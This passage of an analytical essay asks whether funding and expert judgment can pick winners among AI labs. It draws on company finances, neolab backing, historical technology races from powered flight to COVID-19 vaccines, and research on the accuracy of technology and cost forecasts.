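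So far, having more money hasn't kept OpenAI ahead. Anthropic has probably closed most of the gap in compute spending since 2025. Rivals with other sources of money can also catch up, even if investors favor the leader. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in front but warned that the lead could be fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. Four months later, Google briefly took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

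Investing in computing capacity can also hurt a developer if demand falls. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for its capacity even if its customers leave. The contracts it can't cancel are worth about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, so losing even one or two could hurt.

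Pejic thinks the loop is already hurting OpenAI. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts differ. If OpenAI spent a quarter of its planned annual compute budget in that period, its $10 billion in revenue was about 80 cents per dollar of compute, while Anthropic earned about $1.70. OpenAI filed for its own IPO confidentially in June, so outsiders can't examine its long-term contracts as they can Anthropic's. Pejic expects an IPO would value OpenAI well below the $1.25 trillion it has sought from private investors. A lower valuation would mean raising less money and would make the company look weaker.

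Pejic also writes that "cash often translates linearly to model quality", which is too strong. Scaling laws predict steeply diminishing returns, and OpenAI's models were roughly level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index in November even though OpenAI's finances were much weaker. It may be too early to see the effect of those finances on model quality, because money that OpenAI can't raise now would mostly have paid for models in 2027 and later. If OpenAI struggles to raise money and its models then fall behind, Pejic's argument will look much stronger.

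### The neolabs as bets on other approaches

Investors have also put billions of dollars into neolabs, whose founders often think the leading labs are missing something. Details of the funding come mainly from FutureSearch, which has forecast how much compute several neolabs will have by the end of 2028.

| Neolab | What investors are betting on | Known backing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever's search for training methods that generalize better | $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, at a $32 billion valuation |
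| Thinking Machines | AI that people can adapt and work with, from OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati | A deal with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of chips |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun's models of the physical world | No disclosed compute of its own by late November 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience, led by David Silver of DeepMind's AlphaGo | No disclosed chip numbers or contract values |
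| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers from Google | Google as a founding investor, reportedly supplying compute for at least the first year |

None of the five neolabs had a model near the top of either main index by late November. This is weak evidence against their approaches, because Discovery Loop is only four months old and Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would pay for about three weeks of OpenAI's compute in 2026. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Thinking Machines will have 0.7 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2028 and Ineffable Intelligence will have 0.11, while OpenAI already had 1.9 at the end of 2025. A neolab with a better method might have to show that it works at small scale and then persuade someone to fund the large version.

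Investors may be willing to pay for such a demonstration even if they expect most neolabs to fail. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose that an early test has a 10% chance of a good result, and that the project would then have a 10% chance of success:

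value after a good result = 0.1 × 10,000 − 110 = $890  
value of the test = 0.1 × 890 = $89

An investor should pay up to $89 for the test and go ahead only if the result is good. If a much cruder test passes half of all projects, including every one that would succeed, a project that passes has a 2% chance of success and an expected profit of $90. Since a project has a 50% chance of passing, even this test is worth $45.

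An investor who thinks this way can back a neolab without believing that it will probably win, so the size of an early investment is weak evidence of the lab's chances. Such an investment makes sense only if the early results will be informative, which is doubtful for an approach that starts slowly, as Javed expects his to. Investors could easily stop funding such a company too soon.

### How to tell choosing from helping

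When the companies that investors choose do better than the ones they reject, there are two possible reasons:

difference in results = difference there would have been anyway + effect of the money

In Jang and Kaplan's data, startups the firm funded were 17 percentage points more likely to raise at least $10 million than those it studied and rejected. Jang and Kaplan think this is mostly because the firm chose well. It usually invested only $35,000 to $375,000 and didn't focus on helping to run the companies, and many of the startups it rejected found money elsewhere. These reasons don't apply to a frontier lab that receives $65 billion.

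A lottery would be the cleanest way to measure the effect of money. A government with spare compute could choose 40 qualified research teams, give large grants of compute to 20 of them at random, and compare the two groups' results two years later. The groups would be about equally good at the start, so a large difference would probably come from the compute. Nobody will hand out tens of billions of dollars this way, though, and results from small teams might not apply at the frontier.

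Researchers could also look for events that change a lab's resources for reasons unrelated to its quality, as Nanda and colleagues did with venture firms. For example, a fault at a power plant might delay one lab's new data center by six months. If the lab's next models then fell behind by about as much as expected from the lost compute, the lab's success was probably due to its money. Meta's advertising revenue is less useful as evidence because the same business also gives Meta data and thousands of engineers.

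There are too few cases in AI so far to tell whether investment reveals the winner or helps create it. Only about five American labs have had frontier-scale compute, and most of their funding has depended on how good people thought their models were. Several things that could improve a lab's models also usually changed at once. During 2026, for example, Anthropic gained revenue, compute, staff and new AI tools for its own research, and any of these could have improved its models.

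The MIT study suggests a more practical test of whether experts can tell which labs will succeed. A large panel could rate the neolabs now, using standard summaries, and keep the ratings sealed until 2029 so that they couldn't attract money or discourage founders. Because the panel and the investors may like the same labs, the fairest comparison would be between neolabs that had raised similar amounts.

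## What earlier technology races show about foresight

Sealed ratings of the neolabs could not be checked until 2029, but older technology races are already over. For five of them, we know who the rivals were, what informed people expected, who had the most money and what won. We can also ask whether the evidence available beforehand pointed to the winner.

### Langley and the Wright brothers

In 1898 the US War Department gave Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an airplane that could carry a person. He looked like a sensible choice because he ran the Smithsonian Institution, and two years earlier his unmanned, steam-powered model had flown more than half a mile over the Potomac River. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who owned a bicycle shop in Ohio, spent about $1,000 of their own money.

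Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again on December 8. The Wrights flew nine days later, and their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds. Few people had expected either team to succeed. After Langley's first crash, The New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. Even Wilbur Wright had told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

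Someone who knew both teams' work at the end of 1902 could have made a better forecast. Langley put most of his effort into power. His assistant, Charles Manly, built an excellent engine of about 52 horsepower, while the Wrights' engine had 12. But Langley's airframe was largely an enlarged copy of the model, and Manly, who was also the pilot, had no practice at controlling it. The Wrights worked on control first. They tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, then made hundreds of flights in a glider they could steer in every direction, so they already knew how to fly when they still needed an engine and propellers.

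Langley had also run a small-scale test, but it misled him. A model has no pilot, and a frame strong enough at one size can be too weak at four times that size. The Wrights' glider was a better test because it was nearly full size and carried a person.

The case shows that the best-funded team doesn't always win, but it doesn't show that poorly funded teams usually do. Many inventors with little money, now mostly forgotten, also failed to fly.

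### The routes to an atomic bomb

In 1942 the leaders of the American atomic bomb program were considering five ways to make the explosive material. Three would separate the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. A centrifuge would spin uranium gas so that the heavier atoms moved outward, gaseous diffusion would pump the gas through a porous barrier, and electromagnetic separation would bend beams of charged uranium with magnets. The other two would make plutonium in a nuclear reactor, using either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

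The government was paying for all of this work, so no method had a rich backer of its own. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the program, worried that dropping any of the five might mean unknowingly choosing a slower one. In November 1942 he and his colleagues dropped the centrifuge anyway and reduced heavy water to a small backup. The centrifuge's fast-spinning parts kept breaking down, and a production plant would have needed tens of thousands of machines.

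The two remaining uranium plants cost roughly half a billion dollars each, and neither was certain to work. Engineers had no satisfactory barrier for the gaseous diffusion plant when construction began. In 1944 the project added a third method, thermal diffusion, which the Navy had developed separately. The project used all three methods in sequence to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, ending with electromagnetic separation. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium from graphite reactors. A 1942 forecast that any one uranium method would win would have been wrong, because the project combined them.

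The ranking then changed twice. Gaseous diffusion proved cheaper than electromagnetic separation, and by the end of 1946 most of the electromagnetic plant had closed. In the 1950s, German and Austrian engineers whom the Soviet Union had taken prisoner developed a much more reliable centrifuge. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity as gaseous diffusion. America's last diffusion plant closed in 2013, and centrifuges now do almost all commercial enrichment.

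Dropping the centrifuge was not a mistake if the goal was to have a bomb as soon as possible, because its breakdowns in 1942 were good evidence that it would be late. They were poor evidence about which method would be cheapest in 1980, which would have mattered to an investor but which Conant's colleagues had little reason to care about.

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, called light water, both to cool the reactor and to slow the neutrons. In the 1950s, light water was one of several serious options. Britain and France were building reactors that used graphite and gas, and Canada was developing reactors that used heavy water. Gas-cooled reactors "seemed poised to dominate" in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*.

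The US Navy had already chosen light water for submarines, where a small reactor is a great advantage, and its first nuclear submarine went to sea in January 1955. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the later dominance of light water largely to the Navy adopting it early and developing it heavily. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a large head start. General Electric and Westinghouse extended the lead in the 1960s by selling complete power stations at fixed prices, often at a loss.

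In the race between reactor designs, unlike the race to fly, the best-funded option won, and an observer could have seen why. Brian Arthur's lock-in model treats early adoptions as chance events unknown to the observer, but the Navy's light-water submarine was famous. An observer in 1955 who asked which design already had a large customer would have picked light water, while one who compared the reactors' engineering might well have picked gas.

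Cowan adds that experts considered light water inferior to other designs. Its inferiority is hard to prove because nobody developed the others on the same scale. Britain provides a partial test. In 1965 it chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor over light water, and the first station it ordered, Dungeness B, didn't supply electricity until 1983. Poor management caused much of the delay, so the case doesn't settle which design was better, but it suggests that people should be careful about calling a losing technology better when they can judge it only by its promise.

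### The long wait for extreme ultraviolet

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto silicon. The smallest feature they can print in one exposure is roughly

feature size = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where k depends on the process and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. By the late 1990s the best machines were moving to a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and many engineers thought that ordinary lenses would soon reach their limit. IBM had spent heavily on X-rays, Bell Labs was working on electron beams, and a European group led by Siemens was working on ion beams. Intel led a group that in 1997 committed about $250 million to extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers.

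Intel's group picked the right technology but expected it far too early. It hoped to have EUV in factories by the mid-2000s, but Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, didn't start using it in volume until 2018 and 2019. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines need a vacuum and extremely precise mirrors. The light comes from a laser hitting tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second. In 2012 the light sources still produced only about 10 watts, and chipmakers wanted about 250.

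Meanwhile, a cheaper idea filled the gap. Much of the industry had planned to move from 193 to 157 nanometers, which required lenses made of a difficult new material. In 2002 Burn Lin of TSMC argued for keeping the 193-nanometer light and putting water between the lens and the silicon. Water shortens the wavelength by a factor of 1.44:

193 / 1.44 = 134 nanometers

This wavelength is shorter than 157 nanometers, and anyone could have checked the arithmetic in advance. The doubts were about practical problems such as bubbles in the water. Intel dropped its plans for 157 nanometers in 2003. The immersion method, with several exposures for the finest patterns, let chipmakers keep making smaller features until EUV was ready.

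Money helped make the forecast about EUV come true. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to buy 23% of ASML, the Dutch company building the machines, and to give it about €1.4 billion for research. ASML is now the only company that sells them. EUV had always had a physical advantage, because its wavelength is so much shorter, but the customers might have given up on it if they had found another way to keep shrinking their chips.

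### The COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed backed six COVID-19 vaccines, two from each of three technologies. One of the technologies was mRNA, which carries genetic instructions for making a viral protein. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine before. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop. In July 2020 the chief executive of Merck, a leading vaccine maker, warned people not to expect a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of the year.

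| Vaccine | Technology | Protection in main trials | First major authorization |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | 95% | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 94% | December 2020 |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Harmless virus as carrier | About 70% | December 2020, in Britain but never in the US |
| Johnson & Johnson | Harmless virus as carrier | 66%, one dose | February 2021 |
| Novavax | Viral protein | About 90% | December 2021 in Europe, July 2022 in the US |
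| Sanofi–GSK | Viral protein | Not comparable | November 2022, in Europe |

Funding was a poor guide to the order in which COVID-19 vaccine developers finished. Sanofi and GSK received Operation Warp Speed's largest award up to the end of July 2020, worth as much as $2.1 billion, but their vaccine initially produced too weak an immune response in older people and lost most of the market as a result. Pfizer had a $1.95 billion advance order but took no US government money for development, though its partner BioNTech had support from the German government.

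Experience was not a reliable guide either. Merck, an experienced vaccine maker, abandoned both of its own vaccines in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses. Choosing the best technology did not guarantee a good vaccine. CureVac, a German company, also used mRNA, but its vaccine was only about 48% effective. Australia dropped a protein vaccine from the University of Queensland because it made volunteers test falsely positive for HIV.

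Some useful evidence did exist in advance. Researchers had already worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. BioNTech and Moderna, unlike CureVac, also used chemically modified RNA, which laboratory work since 2005 had suggested would help. Many scientists partly blamed CureVac's result on this choice, but they did so after the result was known. By the summer of 2020, early trials had found strong antibody responses to both leading mRNA vaccines, which was good evidence that they would work but weak evidence that they would beat the others.

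### Why famous races mislead

People keep telling the story of Langley and the Wrights because the result is surprising. Suppose that favorites win 70% of all technology races, and that a race becomes famous half of the time when the favorite loses but only a tenth of the time when it wins. The share of famous races that the favorite lost is then

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 68%

Favorites usually win, but a reader of these stories would think they usually lose. The bias can also make a result look more foreseeable than it was, because historians search the losers' records for warning signs and seldom look for the same signs in the winners' records.

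Histories of technology races leave out some cases. When every approach fails, there may be no winner to write about, and a company that works quietly without a rival isn't in a race. Larger collections of forecasts avoid part of this problem, as long as whoever gathered them didn't select the ones that came true.

### How often technology forecasts come true

Published hit rates for technology forecasts range from about one in eight to three in four. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored past forecasts on whether and when the predicted event happened. The research began with 310 forecasts and later grew to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The initial pool for the larger study was 2,279 forecasts from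 300 documents.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020, taken from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each forecast technology existed. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) looks back at 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000.

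Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined forecasts that were closer to picking winners. MIT's magazine Technology Review had named 40 "breakthrough technologies" in four lists between 2001 and 2005. Funk left out seven that were too vague and looked up sales of the other 33, mostly for 2015.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a success | Hit rate |
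|---|---:|---|---:|
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | 310 with the row below | Event within 30% of the predicted time span | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more | | The same | 14% |
| Albright | 100 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Funk | 33 | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

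The scoring rules explain much of the difference. Suppose someone forecasts in 1995 that a certain weapon will exist in 2020, and an army tests a working version in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast the full score because the weapon existed by the deadline. Under the rule used by Fye and colleagues, the forecast fails because the weapon came 15 years early, and the rule allows an error of only 30% of the 25-year forecast period, or seven and a half years, in either direction.

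Kott and Perconti were also generous in what they counted. A technology needed only a tested prototype, an experimental use or an offer for sale in any country, even if no army ever bought it. But they removed caveats from the forecasts, which made some bolder than their authors had intended. Their list includes one forecast that an electromagnetic gun would fly on an aircraft and another that no such gun would be available on land or in the air, so at least one of them was almost bound to do well.

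Accuracy also varied by subject. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright's panel found about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct. He suggested that steady improvements in these technologies were already visible in 1967. These results are encouraging for forecasts about AI, but the forecasts were about whether something would become possible, not which company would do it best.

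None of the hit rates means much without a baseline, because 76% would be poor for easy questions and excellent for hard ones. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for good evidence about forecasts ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from the existing studies, because forecasters rarely gave probabilities and nobody had recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have predicted.

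The studies also treat missed technologies very differently. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a serious limitation. Funk found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that had never appeared on Technology Review's lists, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion). The magazine's editors had named only four of that size, so they caught at most a third of the big successes. The true share is probably lower because Funk didn't try to find every technology they had missed.

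The choice of date could still change that verdict. Natural language processing was on the 2001 list and counts as a miss because Funk put its sales at only $1–5 billion. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annual revenue of over $100 billion from language models.

### How well trend lines work

Prices are easier to score than breakthroughs, because there is a number every year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They pretended to be at some date in the past, fitted each formula to the data up to then, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. The two most important formulas were

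Moore's law: cost = a × e^(−bt)  
Wright's law: cost = a × (total produced so far)^(−w)

Under Moore's law, cost falls by a steady percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law made the best forecasts, but only by a small margin. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports that its advantage is very small, and that the two laws usually err in the same direction.

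The two laws give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* estimates that battery packs get 28% cheaper with each doubling of production, and that production grows 60% a year. At that rate, production doubles about every 18 months, so Wright's law predicts that prices will fall by about 20% a year, a constant yearly rate like the one Moore's law assumes. If production stopped growing, Wright's law would predict a slower fall in prices, while the Moore's law forecast would stay the same.

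A more complicated formula that combined both laws fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. An analyst who can explain every past turn in the AI race may also forecast badly.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly such forecasts go wrong. They used 53 technologies with falling costs and made 6,391 test forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. They treated cost as a random walk with a trend, in which every year adds a new shock that doesn't wear off. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is

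K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. Errors are measured on a logarithmic scale. The first τ in the bracket comes from new shocks adding up, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. For a ten-year forecast, using 16 yearly changes instead of five cuts the typical error by about a quarter. Real errors grew with τ as the formula implies, but they were larger than this version predicts because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond adjusted for this and got a good match.

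The results may make the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no clear fall over the whole period. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones to remove. Technologies that failed early are also unlikely to have left a long price record.

Simple trend-based models have forecast technology costs more accurately than experts in at least one comparison. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six. But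 both the experts and the models overestimated costs for most of the technologies. Six related technologies over at most ten years are too small a sample to show that models always do better.

Battery prices are one example of experts forecasting too cautiously. A database of 1,100 expert forecasts pointed to a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, the market reached that price in 2024.

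Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics than when asked to predict its success. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses expert ratings of a design's complexity and need for customization to estimate how quickly its costs will fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. Similarly, it might be worth asking AI researchers whether a method is easy to copy or needs a new kind of chip, even if they are bad at predicting next year's leader.

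### Forecasting the pace and forecasting the winner

It is tempting to conclude that the pace of a field is predictable and its winner isn't. The arithmetic of trend lines supports this when the rivals are close. Take two technologies whose prices have both fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, with yearly shocks as large as those of solar panels, and suppose that one is now 10% cheaper than the other. If their shocks are independent, Farmer and Lafond's full formula gives these chances:

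| Years ahead | A given one of the two is cheaper than it is today | Today's cheaper one is still the cheaper |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 69% |
| 5 | 86% | 56% |
| 10 | 92% | 54% |

A forecast that a technology will improve gets safer with time, because the trend adds up faster than the shocks do. A forecast of which of two similarly improving technologies will be ahead gets closer to a coin toss, because their trends cancel and leave only the small gap between them and the shocks. The order is easier to predict if both technologies share many of the same shocks, such as a rise in the price of silicon.

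The winner is also easier to predict when the trends differ. Farmer and Lafond compare solar panels with an imaginary rival that costs a third as much but isn't getting cheaper. If the rival's price is as volatile as solar's, the chance that solar is cheaper is 18% after five years, 50% after 11 and 71% after 20. An observer could have named solar as the likely long-run winner while it was still far behind. A similar forecast about AI labs would need evidence that one lab keeps improving faster than the others, and in 2026 no lab did so for long.

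Predicting how fast a field will improve is also different from predicting when a particular event will happen. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. EUV fits this finding, since its supporters named the right technology but missed the date by more than ten years. An expert in 1997 could have forecast well how fast chips would improve and which light would eventually print them, and still have been wrong about what chipmakers would buy in 2005.

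The evidence suggests that people can forecast a regularly measured trend with a known margin of error, and can sometimes see which approach has more room to improve. They are bad at predicting which of several similar rivals will be ahead on a given date. No study has scored all three kinds of forecast for the same technologies, so this comparison draws on separate studies that used different rules.

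### How far the comparison with AI goes

The AI race moves much faster than any of the five earlier races. Nobody in Europe made even a short powered flight until almost three years after the Wrights, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies, took four years to test its own atomic bomb. Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index for twelve days. An early lead like that of light-water reactors takes time to produce trained engineers, suppliers and regulations suited to one design, and no AI model has had that much time. The reactor case is a better guide to the bet on language models as an approach, because people have been designing chips and software around them for years.

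Recognizing a method's value early is also a much weaker reason to bet on its developer when competitors can copy it quickly. The Wrights kept their methods fairly private until 1908, so knowing that they had solved the problem of control was a reason to bet on them in particular. But other labs copied OpenAI's reasoning method within months, and Nikon was selling its own immersion lithography machines within a few years.

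The vaccines are probably the closest match, because several companies succeeded at about the same time and one good product didn't make the others useless. A government that wanted at least one vaccine could back all six without knowing the order. Someone buying shares had a harder problem, because Sanofi and GSK were two years late and missed most of the vaccine sales. Similarly, a hospital that wants a capable AI model in 2027 doesn't much need to know which lab will lead, but an investor in a single lab does. This would change if research automation let a small lead grow by itself, since being a few months late could then matter as much as being two years late did for the vaccines.

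Vaccine makers agreed in advance on what counted as success. Each large trial enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers and used a measure the company had fixed before seeing the results. AI labs compete on indexes whose tests change during the race, and their ranking can depend on how much weight coding gets. The atomic bomb project had a single buyer who could combine the methods and move engineers between them, whereas no one can put Google's chips, Anthropic's coding data and OpenAI's researchers into one model.

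The centrifuge and EUV are good reasons not to dismiss an approach because it is behind. Supporters of models that learn from video or from experience could compare their approach to the centrifuge in 1942, but X-rays and ion beams were also once behind, and chipmakers never returned to them. It is more useful to ask whether more engineering could remove the obstacle. For EUV, the obstacle was mostly the power of the light source, which engineers could measure every year. The neolabs have yet to publish a comparable number for their approaches.

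Trend lines are less reliable for AI than the agreement between 62 technologies might suggest. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in 2026 as it was in 1980, but a point on a capability index has no fixed meaning. The rate of progress can also change. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, so a forecast from the earlier data would have predicted too little progress, as the forecasts for solar panels and batteries did.

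AI offers more chances to test foresight than earlier technology races did. The race to make the first airplane flight happened only once, while AI labs release new models every few weeks and compete on many separate tasks. A forecaster can build a record in a few years that would have taken an observer of reactors a lifetime, though many of the results will depend on the same few events.
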